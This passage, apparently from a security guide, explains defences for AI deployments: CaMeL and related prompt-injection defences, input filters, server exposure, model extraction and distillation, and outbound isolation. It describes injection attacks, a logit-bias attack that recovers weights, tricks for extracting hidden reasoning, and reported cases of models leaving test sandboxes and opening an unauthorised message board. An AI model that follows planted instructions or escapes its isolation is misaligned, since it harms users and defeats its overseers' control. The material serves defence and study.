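1. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the address, fetches the decision and sends the email.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the letter in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
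3. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns an email address. The interpreter rejects any answer that isn't in the form of an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from the letter.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the insurer's rule for recipients. If the address matches the one in the customer database, it sends the message. Otherwise it asks the employee.

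An instruction in the letter to also send other customers' files has no effect, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the letter. If the letter gives the attacker's address, the check in step 5 stops the email or leaves the decision to a person.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents 97 harmless office, banking, chat and travel tasks and tests whether injected text can misdirect them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. Turning on CaMeL's security rules reduced the share of runs it completed from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with another. The rules blocked every attack in the runs that finished, whereas a few attacks succeeded without them.

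*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let few attacks through.

Planning in advance makes CaMeL complete fewer tasks even when its rules are turned off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without the rules on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent gives work to others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models are apparently better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output beforehand, because the planning model can't look at a result and adjust its plan.

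Researchers usually measure this drawback by comparison with an unprotected agent that sends emails and pays bills without asking anybody. Kolluri and colleagues object that real products often ask the user to approve these actions, and therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo, basic data tracking reduced necessary approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the software needs to ask only when it can't tell that an action follows the rules. Tracking could save work for an insurer whose employees already approve every outgoing email.

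### Systems that followed CaMeL

Later designs try to recover the lost tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the planning model may look inside a variable when it needs to. Once the model has done so, the software treats its decisions as untrusted and restricts what the model can do. FIDES can read a to-do list and answer questions about it, but can't carry out the sensitive items on its own. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

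Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planning model the rules so that it can choose a plan that follows them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so for a to-do list with ten sensitive tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. But a user who vouches for the list without reading it has approved all ten tasks.

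Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which first tests its plan on invented data and uses real data only if the plan works. With its rules always on, it completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, and its planning model can declare in advance that it will trust certain data.

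Their work also exposed flaws in CaMeL's tracking. For example, the part of CaMeL that retries failed plans doesn't track data. Whether the rules blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause many retries could learn the secret bit by bit. No attack in the benchmark uses this method, so CaMeL's perfect score doesn't show that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that their own system tracks data correctly, apart from data that the planning model chose to trust.

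*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call separately. For example, an insurer could require an agent that opens a medical report to record the reason before the run ends.

#### Several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent collect job applicants' details from a database and ask a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator correctly treated the text as untrusted, but then included it in its request to the second agent, which treats such requests as trusted. The second agent sent the summary, but it also emailed the details to the attacker.

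The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately, and its interpreter rejects any request that contains text from a tool. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was an average of 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

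#### What tracking cannot stop

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked, and no label can show whether a bill is genuine. Software can block all payments based on files, but that would block genuine ones too.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies CaMeL's trust in the user's first prompt as another gap. CaMeL would therefore have accepted the plan in Anthropic's phishing test, where the attacker's prompt came from an employee.

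Tracking also does little against a poisoned document store if the employee only wants an answer, because the false answer goes to a person who is allowed to read it and the assistant doesn't need a forbidden tool to give it.

### Filters on untrusted text

Filters are meant to recognise or weaken malicious text before the model acts on it. They are much easier to add to an existing assistant than CaMeL, which requires a new design.

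| Method | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | Misses new wording and encoded text |
| Classifier | Uses a trained model to judge whether text contains an attack | Can miss instructions that look like ordinary correspondence, as in EchoLeak |
| Improbable-text check | Flags text that a language model finds unlikely | Misses fluent text, and *PoisonedRAG* found it insufficient |
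| Rewriting | Removes instructions and keeps the rest | May leave an instruction in or remove a genuine request |
| Marking or repetition | Marks outside text, or repeats the user's task after it | The model may still obey the outside text |

Insurance letters are difficult for all these methods because they are full of legitimate instructions. "Please pay the money into my new account" could come from a customer or a thief. If the insurer receives 5,000 letters a day and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, an employee has to check 50 harmless letters every day.

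Many of these filters have failed adaptive tests, in which attackers keep changing their text in response to the defence. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

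Filters are still worth having as one layer of defence. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. These rates reflect the model's training and other safeguards as well as any filters, but they show that an imperfect defence can be effective against someone who tries only once. Most fraudsters can't send an insurer a hundred versions of the same letter without attracting attention, especially if the filter alerts an employee whenever it blocks one.

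A filter can also catch some attacks that data tracking allows, such as a crude instruction to misstate an amount in a summary. It must inspect the text before the main model reads it. Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork can check tool call results this way with a small, fast model. The check delays each call, so an operator might check every customer's letter but skip documents that only a few trusted employees can edit.

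## Inbound access: exposure, authentication and query limits

Permission lists and filters apply only to requests that pass through them, so a stranger who can connect directly to the inference server bypasses them. The simplest case is a server that anyone on the internet can use without a login.

### Model servers open to the internet

Changing one setting in Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, can expose a model to the internet. By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. A user who wants to use the model from another computer can change the address to 0.0.0.0, and Ollama then accepts connections from every network the computer is on. On a rented cloud server, that often includes the internet.

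In *Silent Brothers* (2026), the security research group SentinelLABS describes a search for such servers that it ran with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most of these hosts did not stay online for long. The scans found 36% of them only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. That 13%, about 23,000 machines, is a better estimate of lasting exposure than the total, which may count some computers more than once because home internet connections sometimes change address.

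A reply to a scan shows that a server is reachable, but not that a stranger can use its model. In a separate test described in *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent two harmless questions to each of about 10,600 exposed Ollama servers, and about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. The rest were not necessarily safe, since a server may have been slow or had no model loaded at the time. SentinelLABS writes that the exposed machines often lack authentication but doesn't count how many.

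More than 48% of the hosts in the larger study advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk when the server also lacks a login. The figure shows only that the model can output a tool call. Another program has to carry the call out, and the scan could not detect what that program was allowed to do.

Even if the model has no tools, an attacker can use an open server to write spam at the owner's expense. If the server searches private documents, the attacker can ask the model for passwords in them. The attacker may also exploit a flaw in the server software. Moving the server to an unusual port does not hide it, because Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of the Ollama servers on ports other than the usual one.

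### Gateways, segments and logins

The insurer from the earlier examples can give its inference server a private address, such as one beginning with 10 or 192.168. Internet routers don't deliver traffic to these addresses, so a scan from outside won't find the server. Only the gateway, which customers connect to, needs a public address.

A private address does not protect the server from someone already inside the company's network, for example through an infected laptop. The insurer can therefore divide the network into segments and use a firewall to block all connections between them except the few it needs.

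| Segment | Contents | Connections it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Gateway | Encrypted requests from the internet |
| Inference | Inference server, accelerators | Requests from the gateway |
| Data | Document store | Searches from the assistant's search program |
| Administration | Tools for loading models, changing settings and issuing keys | Administrators' devices, after a login with a second proof of identity |

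With this layout, the infected laptop can't open a connection to the inference server. The server should still check that requests come from the gateway, for example with a certificate, in case somebody misconfigures the firewall.

The administrative interface is on a separate network segment because its commands are powerful. If the address that customers use also accepted the command to load a model, one missing permission check could let a customer replace the model for everyone.

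#### Keys and second factors

Most programs authenticate to a model service with a key, and a thief who copies the key can use the service as if they were its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys and passwords. In related break-ins, attackers stole companies' AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

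The insurer should therefore not build its key into the app it gives customers. The app can log the customer in to the insurer's own server, which holds the key and contacts the model service. If the key also expires every day, a stolen copy stops working within a day.

Administrators can use a stronger login method, such as a physical security key. The key signs a random number together with the website's address, so a fake login page receives a signature that the real site rejects. An automated program can't press the key's button, so it needs short-lived credentials instead.

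None of these controls is specific to AI. In an alert of 30 November 2026, CISA recommended fewer internet-facing systems, phishing-resistant logins, least privilege and segmented networks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The agency had responded to numerous attacks that used language models to automate some of the work, and found that these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. In early October, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and partner agencies, had also advised organisations to turn off unused services and ports.

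### Why copying a model takes many answers

A gateway lets in anyone with a valid account, including a competitor who wants to copy the model. Model extraction uses only permitted queries, so blocking unauthorized access does not prevent it.

Suppose the insurer's fraud model returns only "routine" or "doubtful". Each answer reveals at most one bit of information. If the model labels windscreen claims above a certain amount "doubtful", someone copying the model can find that amount by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 13 queries for a range of 8,192 euros. But the threshold may also depend on the car's age, the region and the customer's earlier claims. Ten properties with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. The person can train a copy on a sample of them, but needs enough answers to cover the cases that matter.

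If the fraud model returned a score such as 0.73, each answer would also show how close the claim was to the threshold, so someone copying the model would need fewer queries. The insurer can make copying harder by returning only the label. Its employees then can't tell a borderline case from an obvious one, unless the insurer shows the score only to them.

An answer from a large language model contains a lot of information, often hundreds of words that include the steps of a solution. A competitor can use it directly as a training example for another model, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor may collect millions of answers to copy a wide range of skills.

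### The 2024 attack on the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried to recover some of a model's actual weights instead of imitating its answers. They targeted the last layer. A language model ends its calculation with a list of *h* numbers and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = **W** × hidden numbers

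The vocabulary is much larger than *h* (some Llama models have 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096), so every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* underlying lists. In a toy model with five tokens and *h* = 2, anyone who has two lists of five scores, neither a multiple of the other, can build every later list by scaling and adding those two. An attacker can collect lists until new ones can be built from those already collected, and the number of independent lists is *h*. The same calculation recovers **W**, except for an unknown *h* × *h* matrix multiplied into it.

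Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined the two features:

1. They sent a prompt and noted the likeliest token.
2. They sent the same prompt again with a large bias on four other tokens, which pushed those four into the top five.
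3. They subtracted the bias and compared the four tokens with the likeliest one, which gave four scores.
4. They repeated this for the next four tokens, and then for other prompts.

A full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries this way. But with OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for only $4 and $12. They also found the value of *h* for gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

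The attack recovered only one layer of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that layer and no obvious way to recover the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines a refinement that leaves less of that layer's matrix unknown. The paper also looks one layer deeper, but describes its contributions as modest.

#### What the providers changed

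OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, using defences like those that the paper suggests. Each suggestion takes something away from customers or from the provider:

| Change | Effect on the attack | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the logit bias | Blocks it in this form | Customers lose a way to control the wording or format of answers |
| Offer only a list of forbidden tokens | Blocks it in this form | Customers can ban a token but not make it likelier |
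| Forbid bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't combine the features |
| Add noise to the scores | Blocks it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Hides *h* if it exceeds a chosen size | The provider has to track prompts across all users, which creates a privacy risk |

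A tenfold increase in cost matters little if the attack is already cheap. Copying babbage's last layer would have cost about $120 instead of $12. Hiding the log-probabilities also doesn't hide the scores completely. An attacker who can still set a bias can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The best method of this kind tested took 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

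### How long a query limit delays a copier

A gateway usually enforces a query limit by giving each account an allowance that refills over time. An account might be allowed 20 requests at once and then one every ten seconds. Many gateways also count tokens, because a request with a 300-page document takes far more computing than a short question. These limits keep one customer from overloading the service, and keep someone with a stolen key from running up a large bill.

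Against extraction, a limit can only buy time:

days needed = total queries ÷ (accounts × daily limit per account)

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) provides figures that can go into this formula. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and an answer. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The table shows how long 16 million exchanges would take if every account used its full limit every day.

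| Accounts | 10 queries a day | 100 queries a day | 1,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,380 years | 438 years | 44 years |
| 100 | 44 years | 4.4 years | 160 days |
| 24,000 | 67 days | 6.7 days | 16 hours |

Each account averaged only 667 exchanges. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Over 60 days, 667 exchanges would be about 11 per day, fewer than many honest customers send.

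Individual campaigns can differ widely from the average. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or thousands per account. With 500 accounts and a limit of 100 requests per account per day, those exchanges would have taken 68 days. A limit delays smaller campaigns less. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries, which 100 accounts could send in ten days under the same limit.

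### Why cheap accounts defeat the limit

If a provider halves its daily limit, a copier can double the number of accounts and finish just as soon. Anthropic's later figures, from September 2026, suggest this is realistic. The last column divides the exchanges evenly among the accounts and days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
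| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 200 queries a day per account would have affected Zhipu's and Alibaba's campaigns, but not Xiaomi's or Moonshot's. Zhipu would have needed 14 days instead of 10. Alibaba would have needed 15,000 accounts to maintain its peak rate, and Anthropic had already found a single reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

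These are Anthropic's own counts, and the three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News by publication. The totals also depend on when Anthropic counted. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. The periods overlap only partly, so the campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have recognised more of its accounts later.

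Resellers, known as "transfer stations", keep accounts cheap. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen keys, and sell access to customers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists "systematic quota and cost optimization" among the attacking companies' known tactics, so they apparently plan around limits routinely.

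A provider can respond by making accounts harder to get. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This reduces the number of accounts in the formula, which a lower query limit does not.

### Detection across accounts

A provider can also look for accounts that belong together and treat them as one customer. If Anthropic had recognised all of MiniMax's accounts from the start and limited them to a combined 10,000 queries a day, 13 million exchanges would have taken more than three and a half years. In practice, a provider that is sure about a group bans it instead of limiting its queries.

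A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) advises providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. It also recommends that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare findings, because a campaign can spread its requests so that no single company sees much of it.

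Model providers usually detect copying after a lot of it has happened. MiniMax had already collected millions of answers from Claude when Anthropic caught it, though it had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the copying, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Copiers can also hide among genuine users, and some resellers mix copying requests with those of ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded. A search for repetitive prompts would probably miss these exchanges, because real people wrote the questions for their own purposes.

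Innocent users can show the same signs. Two hundred students may send nearly identical prompts from one university network on the evening before a deadline. A company may pay for a hundred employees' accounts with one card. To tell such users from someone copying the model, the provider has to keep and compare more information about what its customers do.

### Giving copiers less useful answers

A provider can also make each answer less useful as training data. A model's written reasoning is especially useful to someone training a copy of the model because it shows how to reach an answer. Claude therefore shows a summary of its reasoning, along with a coded reference that the service can use to look up the full text later in the conversation.

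Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, starting a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that the reasoning depends on. This restriction may inconvenience honest developers who shorten long conversations to save money. Seeing only a summary of the reasoning also gives them less information for finding out why the model made a mistake.

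NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. This could spoil the copier's training data without alerting the copier, although the agencies report that the companies already check the quality of answers for such countermeasures. The method is risky if detection is unreliable. An insurer wrongly suspected of copying could receive slightly worse claim summaries for months without knowing why, whereas it would complain if its account were blocked.

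### What strict limits cost honest users

A limit of 100 requests a day would hardly affect someone who asks a chatbot for recipes. A coding agent can make that many requests during one long task because it contacts the model again after each command. The insurer, which processes 5,000 letters a day, would need 50 accounts under that limit, and its traffic would then resemble a small campaign to copy the model.

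Providers can set different limits for different customers. A new account might start at 100 requests a day and get a higher limit after a few months of paid, ordinary use, or as soon as the provider has verified the company behind it. This helps companies that can be verified quickly but delays small developers and people who can't easily prove their identity. Someone who plans to copy the model can also avoid the low starting limit by opening accounts months in advance.

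Per-account limits work much better when strangers can't open accounts. Only the insurer's 30 claims assessors need its fraud model, and each checks at most 80 claims a day. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, a thief with one assessor's stolen login would have to go unnoticed for 1,000 days to get 100,000 answers. Even with all 30 logins, the thief would need more than a month, and the assessors would start to hit their limits on the first morning.

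## Outbound access: allowlists, bandwidth caps and disconnection

Query limits slow down someone who copies a model through its answers, but an intruder who has broken into the server can try to take the weights file. An agent that follows a planted instruction may try to send a customer's documents to a stranger. Both the intruder and the agent need an outbound connection, and on many servers they can open one to any address because the firewall blocks only connections opened from outside.

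### Refusal by default

An operator can set the firewall to block all outbound connections except those a rule permits. At the insurer from the earlier examples, the inference server needs no rule, because it only answers the gateway and the firewall lets each answer return over the connection the gateway opened. The program that runs the assistant's tools needs one rule, which permits connections to the company's mail server.

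The change also blocks a lot of legitimate traffic. Ordinary server software contacts outside services to download updates, check licences, report crashes and set the clock. Each of these functions stops working until somebody adds a rule or provides a substitute inside the network, such as a local store of updates. The insurer can prepare by logging outbound connections for a few weeks without blocking any, then building an allowlist from the log. Somebody has to check what each connection is for before allowing it, because the log will include some that nobody needs and possibly some made by an intruder.

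Refusing connections by default controls who can open one but not what travels over it. An intruder who controls the inference server could still hide data in its answers to the gateway, so the gateway should limit the length of each answer.

### The proxy that enforces the list

Firewall rules usually list numerical addresses. Outside services change these addresses, and a large hosting company may put thousands of websites behind one of them, so a rule meant for one site can permit many others. A proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of other programs, can check names instead:

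1. The firewall lets the assistant's program connect only to the proxy.
2. The program asks the proxy for a connection to `mail.insurer.example` and proves its identity.
3. The proxy checks whether this particular program may use that name.
4. If so, the proxy finds the numerical address, opens the connection and records the program, the name, the time and the number of bytes.

Each program should have its own allowlist. The machine that builds the insurer's software needs to reach the public index of Python packages but not the mail server, and the assistant's email tool needs the reverse.

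Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can record the destination and the amount of data, but not the content. If the operator installs the proxy's certificate on the servers, the proxy can decrypt the traffic and, for example, let a program read pages on a site but not upload files to it. The proxy then handles passwords and documents in readable form, so it needs as much protection as the gateway. Some programs accept only their own maker's certificate and stop working behind a proxy that decrypts traffic.

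### Control of name lookups

To find the numerical address of `mail.insurer.example`, a program sends a query to a resolver, a server that looks up names in the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers, the last of which is usually run by or for the owner of the name. The query can therefore carry a little data out of the network, even if the firewall would block the connection that normally follows. Blocking all web traffic doesn't disconnect a machine that can still use such a resolver.

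The remedy is a resolver that answers only for approved names and refuses all other queries without forwarding them. It should also restrict record types, because DNS can return free text and other data, and most programs need only addresses. The firewall has to block access to every other resolver. If a proxy does all the lookups, the servers behind it don't need to look up outside names.

On 20 September 2026, a mistaken DNS setting gave a model that OpenAI was training limited access to the internet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the company then added blocks in two independent layers and restricted DNS lookups to approved domains and record types. With two layers, one wrong setting is no longer enough to give a model internet access. OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model.

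All of these restrictions get in the way of some legitimate work:

| Restriction | What still works | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | Answers to incoming requests | Automatic updates, outside services |
| Allowlist | Connections to listed destinations | Open web research, any new service that nobody has approved yet |
| Decrypting proxy | Permitted operations at listed destinations | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
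| Restricted name lookups | Lookups of approved names | Services whose supplier moves them to a new name |
| Bandwidth cap | Small transfers | Quick backups, moving models between sites |
| Full disconnection | Work with data already inside | Serving customers online, remote administration |

### What a permitted destination can do

Checking a connection's destination doesn't show whose account a program is using there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* describes this flaw in Anthropic's Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so the allowlist included their domain. But the same domain stores files for other customers, so a program could send a user's files to a stranger's account and still pass the check.

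Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so they can't use a stranger's account. It also blocks certain headers (settings sent with a web request) that would tell the server to fetch data from elsewhere.

An allowlist entry permits everything a program can do at that destination. If the insurer keeps its backups with a cloud storage company, for example, an entry for that company's domain could also allow connections to every other customer's storage. The insurer should restrict the entry to its own account and to the operations the backup program needs. A destination with a single function, such as a time server, is easier to approve than one that stores files, runs code and sends messages.

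A permitted service can also have flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models in a cyber security evaluation got through an internal service for installing software packages and reached the internet and other companies' systems. The service needed internet access to download packages, so every test environment that used it depended on that one program for its isolation.

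### What OpenAI changed

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a new design for its research clusters. The design assumes that an attacker or a model may take over any single program, service or machine, including through a previously unknown flaw.

The clusters may now contact only approved destinations, and OpenAI is also restricting indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access and can only use a service that stores copies of web content. Other research projects may use that service to fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval.

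OpenAI runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a second, independent set in the cluster. It is adding controls to stop workloads and hacked services from changing their own network limits, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach.

An operator without OpenAI's resources can apply the same idea to a package service by splitting it in two. One half downloads approved packages from the internet. The other half has no internet access and gives the test machines copies of those packages, so exploiting a flaw in it doesn't give direct internet access. Developers do have to wait for new packages, though.

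The work held up OpenAI's research. Right after the incident, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that used its frontier models and could execute code, and it says that meeting the new standards caused great cost and delay. It was still making some of the changes when it published them in August.

### Testing isolation

A simpler failure led to three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. An outside evaluator's test environment was supposed to be offline, but its internet access had mistakenly stayed open, and models reached real computer systems from it.

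Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its own computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default because of a company-wide security effort that began in April. In that effort, the company had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them itself:

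1. The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model's own API, the interface through which programs use it, and the keys for the API stay outside the sandbox.
2. The evaluator checks this configuration before every evaluation.
3. Before the evaluation, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape. It does this without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, while people watch closely. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.
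4. The evaluator confirms that the tasks have a solution.
5. During the run, a monitor that knows the permitted targets watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside those targets, the monitor alerts a person and the exercise ends.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

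Giving agents tasks they can solve helps keep them isolated, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. OpenAI's figures support this. The July evaluation included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

Anthropic also recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the second sentence may be false, and a model that relies on it may treat the real systems it reaches as part of a simulation. The first sentence still applies after such a mistake, though neither sentence blocks access.

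The insurer could automate the second practice with a small program that runs inside the sandbox before each session. The program tries to open one public website by name and another by IP address, look up an unapproved domain name, and connect to a different segment of the company's network. All four attempts should fail. The program then tries to reach a permitted destination, which should succeed. Without this fifth check, a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass the test. The program should run again whenever somebody changes the configuration.

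This kind of test finds wrong settings but not unknown flaws in a permitted service. After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents search for such flaws. According to Diario TI, the agents received goals, such as reaching an outside server, along with the code and configuration details of isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines and ways for agents to communicate through shared hardware. OpenAI also says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding the activity from its monitors. This does not rule out their having found routes that were harder to exploit or to hide, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* has a section titled "Finding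 novel paths to the internet".

OpenAI fixed flaws that the agents found and contributed fixes to open-source software. It has reserved computing power to run tests like these continuously, and it now considers the results when deciding whether frontier training can go ahead. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes, so the evidence that they work still comes mostly from OpenAI.

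### How long it takes to copy the weights

If an intruder does find a way out, the speed of the connection determines how long the operator has to react. Network speeds count bits and file sizes count bytes of eight bits each, so

transfer time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the operator caps outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

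| File | Size | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same weights at a quarter of the precision | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, half a byte each | 35 GB | 4.7 minutes | 47 minutes | 7.8 hours |
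| A claim file with photographs | 20 MB | 0.16 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 16 seconds |

A quantised copy of the model that stores each number in four bits instead of sixteen is a quarter of the size, so it takes a quarter of the time to send out. It may be slightly less capable than the original but still worth stealing. An operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest valuable copy that it keeps, or that an intruder could make on the server.

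A bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets such as the claim file or a password. Only the allowlist, or keeping the secret out of reach, can protect them.

#### What has to happen in that time

The operator has to notice the transfer, decide that it isn't legitimate and cut the connection. OpenAI's technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert is in the most severe category, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the run.

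Together that is up to an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could send 450 gigabytes in an hour, enough to copy any model in the table except the largest. At 10 megabits per second, they could send 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model.

The one-hour figure also depends on everything going to plan. Diario TI reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitoring detected the model's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic stop failed, and it took about two and a half hours for somebody to stop the run by hand. An intruder copying a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second would have finished in that time. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, they would have copied about 11 gigabytes.

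People can also fail to pass on what they notice. One team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

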